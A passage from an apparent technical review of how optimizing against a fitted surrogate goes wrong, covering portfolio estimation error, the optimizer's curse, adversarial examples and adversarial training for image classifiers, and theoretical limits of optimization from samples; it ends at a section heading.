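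In 2006 Mark Kritzman used two worked examples to argue that the charge of error maximization was hype. Michaud (2019) disputed this in a comment on Kritzman's article. Worked examples can't settle how much estimation error costs investors in practice, because that depends on which assets they hold and how much data they have.

A test on real returns is more informative. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), the published version of their paper, DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 optimizing methods with the rule of putting 1/N of the money in each of N assets. In seven datasets, they fitted each method to past returns and measured how its portfolio performed afterwards. No method was consistently better than 1/N on the Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility), the certainty-equivalent return (the risk-free return an investor would consider equally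 good), or the amount of trading required.

Several of the 14 methods were designed to cope with estimation error. The 2006 draft reports that the unconstrained ones did much worse than both 1/N and the methods that banned negative weights. The best Sharpe ratios came from a method that bans negative weights, ignores expected returns, and chooses the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance. This fits the draft's finding that errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in covariances. But this method's advantage over 1/N was not statistically significant in any dataset.

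DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the basic method would need before it could be expected to beat 1/N. With figures typical of the US stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors usually fit these models to five or ten years of returns. More assets make the problem harder because there are more quantities to estimate and because 1/N is itself better diversified.

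The result covers one kind of market, and other researchers have since found settings where mean-variance optimization beats 1/N, including some with short histories and many assets. According to the draft, optimization should win when the history is long, the assets are few and the best portfolio is much better than an equal split. Equal weighting is also a strong default for stocks, while an engineer choosing among a thousand arbitrary designs has no equivalent.

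### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse is the overestimation that comes from picking the highest of several noisy estimates, and it can occur even when no matrix is involved. Suppose a surrogate scores 1,000 options that all have a true value of zero, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with variance 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest will be about 3.2. Anyone who chooses that option and trusts its score will expect 3.2 and get zero.

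James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest cases, in which all the options are equally good. The expected overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations of the error for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. It then grows slowly, from 3.2 for 1,000 options to about 4.9 for a million. This slow growth depends on the errors being normally distributed, and the overestimate can be much larger if a surrogate is occasionally wrong by a huge amount.

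The general proof needs neither normal errors nor independent ones. Let x* be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

f̂(x*) − f(x*) ≥ f̂(b) − f(x*) ≥ f̂(b) − f(b)

The first step holds because x* has the highest estimate, and the second because b has the highest true value. If every estimate is right on average, the last expression averages zero, so the first averages at least zero. It averages exactly zero only if there is no chance of picking an inferior option.

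The curse weakens when the options differ clearly, because noise is then less likely to determine the choice, but it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had made the expected overestimate too small. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54, not 0.22 as they first reported, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

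Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is 0.5 units too high on average. If the errors always match, the two estimates are equal and the average overestimate is zero. A surrogate tends to make similar errors on similar designs, so the curse is weaker when choosing among 1,000 small variations on one design than among 1,000 unrelated designs.

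Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, notes that the curse produces a false expectation but not necessarily a bad choice. If the options start out equally promising and the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the only mistake is to believe its estimate. That mistake matters when whether to go ahead, or how much to spend, depends on the estimate.

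When some estimates are noisier than others, the choice itself can be wrong. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and has no error. The other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine of these boxes hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the highest label, 60, gets five fewer coins than the box marked 50 holds.

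### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what one knew beforehand. In the simplest version, the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², called the prior, and each estimate y has a normal error with variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives the average true value of an option, given its estimate:

m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (y − m)

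This is the posterior mean. It moves each estimate towards m, and moves it further when the error variance is large compared with the real differences between options. Brainard's formula has the same structure, multiplying t/g by g²/(g² + v), but it shrinks the action rather than the estimate.

The boxes show how it works when nobody supplies a prior. The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 72. The dice account for about 67 of that, leaving about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The fraction in the formula is therefore 5/72, or about 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to about 49. That is just below 50, so the sure box is the better choice. Nine labels are too few to estimate the variance well, but they are enough to show that the 60 is mostly noise.

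Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows in a short derivation. An option's posterior mean is, by definition, its average true value given the estimates. The choice depends only on those estimates, so knowing which option was chosen adds no information, and that option's average true value equals its posterior mean. The same argument shows that, on average, this choice is at least as good as picking the highest raw estimate.

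All this assumes that the prior is right. Suppose the true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors also have variance 1. The best of 1,000 options will then have an estimate of about 4.6. The formula halves this to 2.3, which is what the option is worth on average. With the same prior, the top estimate among the 1,000 worthless options shrinks from 3.2 to 1.6, so the decision-maker is still disappointed by 1.6. A very wide prior shrinks the estimates very little, so nearly all of the curse remains. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* predicts that this will be the usual failure, because people who know little tend to choose wide priors. It suggests estimating part of the prior from the scores themselves, as in the example with the boxes.

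The formula also needs the error variance, σ², for each option. If σ² is the same for every option, shrinkage lowers every estimate above the mean but never changes which option comes first. Shrinkage can move a search away from a bad option only if someone knows that the estimate for that option is especially unreliable, which is hardest to know for off-distribution options.

Another remedy, which needs no prior, is to choose the option with one set of estimates and value it with a second, independent set. The errors that made the option look good then don't carry over into its estimated value. A new true evaluation of the chosen option provides an independent estimate, but a second surrogate may not, because two models of the same kind fitted to similar data can share a bias.

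Bastani and colleagues measured how large the remaining error can be. They simulated refugee placement with realistic data but made employment independent of the assignment, so that no policy could do better than chance. When they used fitted models both to choose the placements and to evaluate them, they still found predicted gains in employment of around 60%. Published studies of refugee placement evaluated this way had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Those gains may be real, but the method would have produced similar figures even if they were not.

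The practice is common. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science*, where Smith and Winkler had described the curse, for papers that fitted a model to data, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. They found 55. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement from a fitted model, and 35 of those 53 used the same model that had produced the decision.

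## Adversarial examples in image classifiers, 2013 onward

An image classifier is a surrogate for human judgement. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, and for each class it produces a score that predicts whether a person would see that class in a new picture. The intervention is a change to the pixels, and the true evaluation is to show someone the changed picture. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and a search can adjust all of them at once.

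Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to a picture x that would make a network give it a chosen label l. Every pixel had to stay between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they minimized

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is high when the network gives l a low probability. They adjusted c to find a small change that still produced the label. This is an inversion of the classifier with a penalty on the size of the intervention.

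Szegedy and colleagues found a small change that caused a misclassification for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The best-known of the networks was AlexNet, which sorts photographs from a large collection called ImageNet into 1,000 classes. Over 64 photographs, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. People could hardly see any difference, but AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs printed in the paper as ostriches.

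Random changes to an image cause far fewer errors than optimized ones. One small network correctly classified all its training images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Optimized changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every image, while random noise five times as large caused errors on 5% of them.

Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Examples made for the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the rates were 43% and 2.7%. A second surrogate is therefore a weak check on the first, even if it is trained on separate data.

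### Why high dimension favours the search

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a plain weighted sum is vulnerable to adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, the weights have an average absolute value of m, and a search may change each input by at most ε. The search can increase the score most by raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε, which adds εmn to the score.

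With 10,000 inputs (n), an average weight size of 0.1 (m) and a change of 0.01 per input (ε), the score rises by 10 if each change has the same sign as its weight. If the direction of each change is random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about εm√n, or 0.1. Both sets of changes alter each pixel by the same amount, and a person would give the picture the same label after either one, so the 10-point rise is almost entirely error.

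The aligned change raises the score √n times as much as a typical random one, which is 10 times as much for 100 inputs and 100 times for 10,000. Even the best of a million random changes would raise the score by only about 0.5 points, compared with 10 for the aligned change. The optimizer's curse grows slowly with the number of options for the same reason. A search that uses the gradient has the sign of every weight, so it can find the aligned change in one step. A very large test set of ordinary pictures could easily contain no aligned change. The same arithmetic applies to other linear surrogates with many inputs, including the probe directions that researchers use to steer language models.

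Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that a deep network is close enough to a weighted sum for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's loss depends on each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.25, the altered MNIST digits were still easy to read, but a linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

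Two obvious remedies did little to reduce errors on adversarial images. Averaging twelve networks left an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group. Training on images with random noise left error rates of 86% to 90%, because random noise usually barely changes the score and so gives the network little to learn from.

Researchers still dispute how far the linear explanation goes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network's function bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. This rules out a strict version of the explanation, in which the network is a single linear function between the two images. However, a function with many small bends can still rise steadily, which is enough for the attack to work.

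Other researchers have tried to explain adversarial examples by geometry alone. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) summarizes proofs that if a classifier divides a high-dimensional cube or sphere into a few sizeable regions, most points lie close to a region with a different label. These proofs apply to any such classifier, however well trained. But they treat all points in the cube as equally likely, whereas natural photographs occupy a tiny part of it and most of the rest looks like static to people.

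### Pictures made from nothing

A search can also start without a photograph and build a picture to maximize a class score. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, did this with an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly alters a set of pictures and keeps the highest-scoring one for each class. On MNIST, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce pictures that looked like static to people but that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

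Nguyen and colleagues then tried ImageNet with a generator that draws regular patterns, such as symmetric or repeated shapes. People had already used this kind of generator to breed recognizable pictures by hand, so the search could have found some too, and the researchers hoped it would. After 5,000 generations, the network's median confidence was 88%, similar to its confidence on natural photographs, but most of the pictures were unrecognizable. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognizable pictures, which the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

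Many of the pictures had some features of the class the network assigned them. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The network had learned to tell 1,000 classes apart, and a few distinctive details are enough for that. It was never trained to give a low score to pictures that belonged to none of the classes. The set of images it labels "starfish" can therefore be far larger than the set of starfish photographs, and a search can end up anywhere in that larger set.

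Adversarial images aren't always meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw such images and had to choose the label a computer was most likely to give. They did much better than chance on most of the images, but guessing a computer's label for an image is different from seeing the labeled object in it.

Adding the fooling pictures to the training data as a separate class gave mixed results. On MNIST, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and retraining 15 times, and the search still found new pictures with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same kind of generator to the new class. It had learned to detect the generator's style, which would offer little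 protection against a search that produced pictures in another style.

Researchers who wanted to see what a network had learned ran into the same problem. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to making pictures that strongly activate chosen parts of a network, reports that unrestricted optimization gives images full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns. It describes three kinds of restriction that produce clearer pictures:

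- Frequency penalties discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. They remove much of the noise but also blur real edges.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly before each step, so a pattern that works only in one exact position stops helping.
- Learned priors confine the search to pictures that resemble real data, for example by searching only among the outputs of a second network trained to generate images.

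Learned priors give the most realistic pictures, but it can be hard to tell which details came from the classifier and which from the prior. A realistic result is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned what the object looks like.

### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether the patterns that attacks exploit carry real information about the classes or are accidents of training that would disappear with enough data.

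"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes an experiment that began with an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, the researchers picked a new class and made a small adversarial change so that the classifier assigned the picture to it. They then replaced the correct label with the new one. To a person, the dataset looked mislabelled, with a dog marked as a cat and a ship marked as a frog. They trained a new network from scratch on this dataset and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

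They ran the experiment both with random new labels and with a fixed rule that gave every picture in a class the same new label. They also repeated it on a subset of ImageNet.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

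Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because what a person sees in each picture consistently points to the wrong class. A network that learned only from visible shapes would call every dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must come largely from the small adversarial changes, so those changes contain patterns that also distinguish real dogs from real cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because they predict the label in ordinary pictures but a small change can reverse them.

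The online journal *Distill* published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that ordinary visible features partly explain the random-label result. The attack can add a faint trace of the new class's visible appearance, and a simple linear model using only such robust features reached 23.5% accuracy. On the fixed-rule dataset, the same model reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so these features don't explain the 43.7% accuracy on that dataset.

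Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples to fool one network while ten others still gave the correct label. These examples fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, accuracy on correctly labelled photographs was only 2.5%, compared with 23.7% or 33.2% for standard attacks, depending on how the size of a change was measured.

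Some adversarial examples exploit real, predictive patterns in the data, and others exploit quirks of a single network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted this and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples exploit real patterns. They argued that fixing the quirks would leave those patterns in place. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) narrowed the claim further, finding that non-robust features are useful to networks trained in the same way but not to networks trained with a different kind of objective, such as filling in missing parts of a picture.

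More data of the same kind should help with errors that come from overfitting. In an example from Nakkiran, tiny changes fooled a network trained to distinguish nearly black pictures from nearly white ones only because it had memorized wrong labels. But more photographs wouldn't remove a pattern that does predict the label, because each new batch would confirm it. Adding a faint cat pattern to a photograph of a dog changes the score without changing the animal, just as turning a barometer needle by hand doesn't change the weather. To learn that the pattern can change while the animal stays the same, the network needs pictures in which someone has changed the pattern and kept the label.

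### Adversarial training

Adversarial training provides such pictures. At each step, the developer searches for the small change that most increases the network's loss on a training picture, then trains the network to give the changed picture its original label. In symbols, training minimizes the average over the data of

max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)

where y is the correct label and δ is any change within a size limit. Conservative objective models, a method for offline design, later borrowed the idea of searching for a surrogate's errors during training.

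Goodfellow and colleagues found adversarial examples with a single gradient step and trained the network on them, which reduced its error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network also made slightly fewer mistakes on ordinary digits. But its average confidence on the adversarial digits it misclassified was still 81%.

Stronger attacks take more computation. Nakkiran's used ten gradient steps per picture, and training with the same number would need about eleven passes through the network for every one in ordinary training. Such training also lowers accuracy on harder datasets. A small example, based on a model that Ilyas and colleagues analysed, shows why.

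Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs using two measurements with independent, normally distributed errors. The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It relies heavily on the second measurement, and a change of 0.2 is enough to move that measurement from a typical cat value to a typical dog value.

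According to Ilyas and colleagues' analysis, adversarial training works roughly as if every measurement had extra noise. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to both measurements changes the weights to about 0.5 and 0.1.

| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy after the worst change of size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 9% |
| Robust | 0.5 and 0.1 | 84.6% | 79% |

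The robust classifier gives up a measurement that is very informative as long as nobody tampers with it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures for 186 adversarially trained models on four benchmarks. Where a standard model with the same architecture was available for comparison, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark.

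The example also shows why inverting a robust classifier gives more meaningful results. Gradient ascent moves each measurement in proportion to its weight. With the standard classifier, it moves the second measurement 40 times as far as the first, although real cats and dogs differ ten times as much on the first. The resulting input gets a very high cat score but doesn't look like any cat in the data. With the robust classifier, gradient ascent moves the first measurement five times as far as the second, which is much closer to how the animals really differ.

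*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) started from random noise and searched for a picture with the same internal representation as a target photograph. With standard networks, the search produced nothing meaningful. When the search started from a different photograph, a robust network produced a picture that resembled the target, while a standard network often produced one that still looked like the starting photograph.

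In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) used one adversarially trained classifier to generate pictures, fill in missing parts and sharpen blurry images. In each case, they searched for pixels that increased a class score. The same kind of search had produced fooling images five years earlier, but it worked here because the surrogate was adversarially trained.

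### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers are still easy to fool. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 75.3% when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 steps, the figures are 78.8% and 62.1%. These results come from a public leaderboard and cover only the kinds of attack it includes. Its newest entry dates from 2024, so the results may miss more recent progress.

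Researchers haven't agreed on why adversarial examples exist. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that a major cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one affects others. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only whether adversarial training changes superposition, so it is still unclear whether superposition causes the vulnerability in networks of realistic size.

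In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random static and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that the picture belonged to a chosen class. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the finished pictures varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, natural photographs of a single class varied in about 10.

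Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy accepted a narrower range of pictures, and the search had to change the starting static more to reach one. Even for the most robust networks, the accepted pictures varied in about 250 directions. This is a correlation, and the measurements of range and distance aren't fully independent. If almost any static needs only a small change to be confidently classified as a cat, the finished pictures will vary in nearly as many directions as the static they started from.

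Standard networks and a network with 43% robust accuracy produced pictures that looked like static for every class. Only more robust networks produced recognizable animals, and only for a few classes. The network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer, all from classes where its pictures varied in relatively few directions.

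## Why accurate prediction does not guarantee a good optimum, 2015 onward

An image classifier can label nearly every ordinary picture correctly and still fail on the pictures that a search produces. Better training or more data cannot always prevent this kind of failure. In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) proved that for some problems, a realistic amount of data can be enough to predict nearly every case but not enough to find the best one, whatever the training method.

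### Learning from samples and optimizing from samples

The usual definition of successful learning is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives cases drawn at random from some source, along with their true values, and returns a surrogate. The surrogate is approximately correct if its average error is small on new cases from the same source. The learner is probably approximately correct if it returns such a surrogate for all but a small share of the datasets it could have received. A class of functions is PAC learnable if the number of cases needed grows polynomially with the problem's size n, meaning no faster than a fixed power such as n² or n³.

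This guarantee covers new cases from the same source, but an optimizer can choose any case, including one the source would almost never produce.

Balkanski and colleagues studied maximum coverage, in which, for example, an advertiser can buy space on k of n websites and wants to reach as many people as possible, counting each person once. Coverage functions are learnable from any source of sample selections, meaning that a surrogate can come within any chosen percentage of the truth on nearly all new selections from the same source. An advertiser who can test selections can also optimize coverage easily with a greedy algorithm, which keeps adding the website that brings in the most new readers and reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the largest possible audience.

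In optimization from samples, an algorithm can't test selections of its own choosing. It sees polynomially many random selections and the audience each one reached, and must then return a selection of k websites. It can use unlimited computing time and doesn't have to fit a surrogate. Balkanski and colleagues proved that, whatever distribution the random selections are drawn from, no algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the largest possible audience for every coverage function. The guaranteed fraction is at most 2^(−Ω(√log n)), where Ω hides a constant, and it approaches zero as n grows.

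### Why the data don't reveal the best choice

In a simple example, an advertiser can buy space on 100 of 1,000 websites, which form ten groups of 100. Each website has 1,000 readers, and no two groups share readers. In nine of the groups, all 100 websites have the same 1,000 readers. In the remaining group, no two websites share a reader, so buying that whole group reaches 100,000 people. Every past campaign used at most one website from each group, so it reached exactly 1,000 people per website, and the records would be the same whichever group had no shared readers.

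Two simple surrogates fit these records perfectly, and would also be exactly right about any new campaign of the same kind:

| Surrogate | Prediction for one shared group | Prediction for the good group | Prediction for ten websites from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people per website | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 people per group used | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Truth | 1,000 | 100,000 | 19,000 |

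An advertiser using the first surrogate may buy a shared group expecting to reach 100,000 people and reach only 1,000. An advertiser using the second spreads the money over all ten groups and does better than predicted, but never learns that another choice would have reached five times as many people. A surrogate can therefore fail by underestimating the best option as well as by overestimating a bad one.

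If the good group is equally likely to be any of the ten, no method that uses only the records can reach more than 19,000 people on average. Nothing in the records distinguishes the groups, so a selection of 100 websites contains an average of ten from the good group, which reach 10,000 people, and the other nine groups add at most 9,000. The advertiser can find the good group in at most nine trials by buying two websites from one group at a time and checking whether the pair reaches 1,000 people or 2,000.

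The example depends on past campaigns that happened to avoid buying two websites from the same group. Balkanski and colleagues needed a construction that would hide the best selection whatever the source. They kept the groups, one good and the rest bad, and added a large number of masking elements. The value of a selection S is

f(S) = (1 − m)(g + b) + m⁺

Here g is the contribution of the elements from the good group, and b is the contribution of those from the bad groups. The masking elements in S contribute m⁺ and cover a fraction m of what the groups would have contributed.

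The groups make up a tiny share of all the elements, so a small random selection almost never contains more than a few elements from any one group. Balkanski and colleagues chose the functions so that good and bad groups contribute the same amount up to that number of elements, and very different amounts beyond it. In the website example, the contributions match for one element. In the proof, they match for up to log log n elements, which requires solving a system of linear equations. A large random selection contains so many masking elements that m = 1 and the groups add nothing. The value of a small or large random selection is therefore the same whichever group is good.

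For example, with ten billion elements, and ignoring small corrections in the proof, there are 100 groups of 10,000 elements, and the optimizer may choose 10,000 elements. About 99.99% of all elements are masking elements. Covering everything takes at least a million of them, so a very large sample can hide the groups, but an optimizer limited to 10,000 masking elements covers only about 1%. Even if an algorithm works out which elements belong to the same group, it can't tell which group is good, so its selection contains, on average, a hundredth of the good group.

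Predictions stay accurate for the same reason. A surrogate that marks the wrong group as good is still accurate on nearly every selection from the source. It is inaccurate on selections concentrated in a single group. The source almost never produces these, but the best selection is one of them.

This is a worst-case result. Whatever the source, every algorithm does badly on some coverage function, but many real problems may be much easier.

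### Minimizing submodular and convex functions

Balkanski and Singer (2017), in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*, found the same gap in a problem that algorithms can solve efficiently when they can query the function. A submodular function has diminishing returns, meaning that adding an element to a set increases the value by no more than adding it to any of its subsets. The gap can therefore arise without the difficulty of maximum coverage, which is hard to solve exactly even with tests.

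Their simplest construction has n elements, of which √n are special. If a set S is missing at least one special element, its value is 1/2 + |S|/(2n), where |S| is the number of elements in S. If S contains every special element, its value is the number of other elements in S divided by 2n. The set containing only the special elements therefore has a value of 0, the lowest possible.

When n = 10,000, 100 of the elements are special. If each element has an even chance of being in a sample, the probability that a sample contains all 100 is about one in 10³⁰. The surrogate 1/2 + |S|/(2n) will therefore be exactly right about every sample anyone ever sees. Its minimum is 1/2, at the empty set. That prediction is also correct, so evaluating the true function on the empty set would show no error, even though the true minimum is 0.

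Very large samples would reveal the special elements, so the full proof again adds masking elements. The resulting functions take values between 0 and 1 and are PAC learnable from samples drawn from any distribution. But no algorithm using polynomially many samples can guarantee a value within less than 1/2 − o(1) of the minimum, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

A coin toss does about as well. Let N be the set of all elements and S the best set. Submodularity gives

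f(∅) + f(N) ≤ f(S) + f(N∖S) ≤ f(S) + 1

so choosing between the empty set and N at random gives an average value within 1/2 of the minimum. In the worst case, then, polynomially many samples are worth almost nothing.

Convex functions have no false minima to trap a search, but they can still be hard to minimize from samples. Balkanski and Singer (2017) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* that finding a useful approximation to the minimum can take exponentially many samples in the number of variables, even when the function is PAC learnable. With polynomially many samples, no algorithm can guarantee an additive error below 1/2 − o(1) for all convex functions with values between 0 and 1. Balkanski and Singer also found classes of functions and sampling distributions for which polynomially many samples are enough.

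### Accuracy everywhere, or along the search path

Accuracy on every set, not just typical ones, can guarantee a good result if the error is small enough. Balkanski and colleagues showed that the greedy algorithm keeps its guarantee of about 63% if the surrogate is within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² of the truth on every set. For 1,000 websites, that means an error of at most one part in a million. But any fixed percentage error, however small, can be too large. Singer and Vondrák's *Information-theoretic lower bounds for convex optimization with erroneous oracles* proves similar impossibility results for convex functions when an algorithm can query any point but every value it receives may contain a small error.

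However, if a set is worth only as much as its best single element, samples can be enough to find an optimal set even when they aren't enough to learn the function accurately everywhere.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, require the surrogate to be accurate only at the points where the optimizer evaluates it. For the greedy algorithm, they assume that the true function is submodular and never decreases when an element is added, and that the surrogate is within a factor of 1 ± β of the truth on every set the algorithm evaluates. They prove a lower bound on the true value of the final selection, which the table gives for a selection of 100 elements.

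| Largest error on the path (β) | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 58% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 4% |

Errors can build up over 100 choices, so the surrogate's error must be well below 1% to keep most of the guarantee. This condition applies to every set the greedy algorithm evaluates. At each step, the algorithm evaluates every element it could add, so choosing 100 of 1,000 websites involves about 95,000 sets.

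A second theorem covers maximizing a non-negative submodular function, with no limit on the size of the set, using local search that adds or removes one element at a time. If the surrogate is exact along the search path, local search is guaranteed to reach about a third of the best value. With 1,000 elements and an error of 0.1%, the guarantee falls to about a seventh.

For convex minimization, Qian and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which steps downhill and moves back to the nearest allowed point if it leaves the allowed region. They assume that this region is closed and convex with diameter D, that the true function is smooth enough to have a continuous gradient, and that the gradient's length is at most G. The surrogate's gradient must be within ζ of the true gradient at every point the search visits. After T steps of a suitable size, the average of the visited points has a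 true value within

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the minimum. More steps shrink the first term but not the second. With 10,000 variables that each range from 0 to 1, D is 100, so a gradient error of 0.001 can contribute 0.1 to the final error.

These theorems don't contradict the impossibility results, because they don't provide a way to obtain a surrogate that is accurate on the path. Together, the two results imply that no learner can obtain a surrogate accurate enough on the path for every coverage function from polynomially many samples. The website example fails at the second step, when the greedy algorithm has chosen one website and considers another from the same group. The records can't show whether the second website would bring 1,000 new people or none.

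The path also depends on the surrogate, so nobody knows where the surrogate needs to be accurate until it has been fitted. Qian and colleagues' practical method builds artificial paths from the dataset by linking poor designs to better ones nearby, then trains a model to continue those paths. It had the best average rank of 25 methods on the Design-Bench tasks, but Qian and colleagues describe its link to the theorems as "motivational rather than a formal implication".

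### Correct order

Maximization depends only on the order of the predictions, so Lyu and colleagues measure how often a surrogate gets the order wrong. They call a design near-optimal if its true value is within ε of the best. Their ranking error is the probability that the surrogate scores a random near-optimal design no higher than a random worse one.

For a surrogate trained to rank designs, they prove that this error is at most the sum of four terms: the ranking error on the training pairs, a term for the model's flexibility, a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, and a term for the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter. The main assumption is that the loss for each pair lies between 0 and 1. If a smoothed version of the loss also changes at a limited rate as the designs change, the mismatch term grows with the average distance from the near-optimal designs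 to the data.

They compare this with a bound for surrogates trained on squared error, which multiplies the training error by 8/γ², where γ is the smallest difference in true value between a near-optimal design and a worse one. If γ is 0.1, the multiplier is 800, so a mean squared error of 0.001 guarantees only that the ranking error is below 0.8. If the true function is continuous, designs on either side of the near-optimal cutoff can usually be arbitrarily close in value, so γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

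Lyu and colleagues conclude that training a surrogate to rank designs is provably better than training it on squared error under certain conditions, but the bounds they compare rest on different assumptions. The proof for squared error treats the training data as if half came from near-optimal designs, so its bound has no mismatch term, while the ranking bound includes one. A looser upper bound also doesn't mean the actual error is larger.

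A low ranking error doesn't guarantee a good choice either, because it is also an average. The surrogate in the earlier example misjudges only the worst of 10,000 candidates, but scores it highest. If 500 candidates count as near-optimal, that surrogate misorders only one in 9,500 of the pairs made up of a near-optimal candidate and one that is not.

Lyu and colleagues trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs for the Branin function, a standard test problem with two variables and three equally good optima. The surrogate trained on squared error missed some of the high-scoring regions, while one trained mainly to rank good designs above poor ones recovered all three peaks. The ranking surrogate thus succeeded beyond the range of recorded scores, although with two variables some training data still lay close to the missing regions. For every training method, the ranking error rose as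 the researchers included designs further from the data.

### Correct slopes

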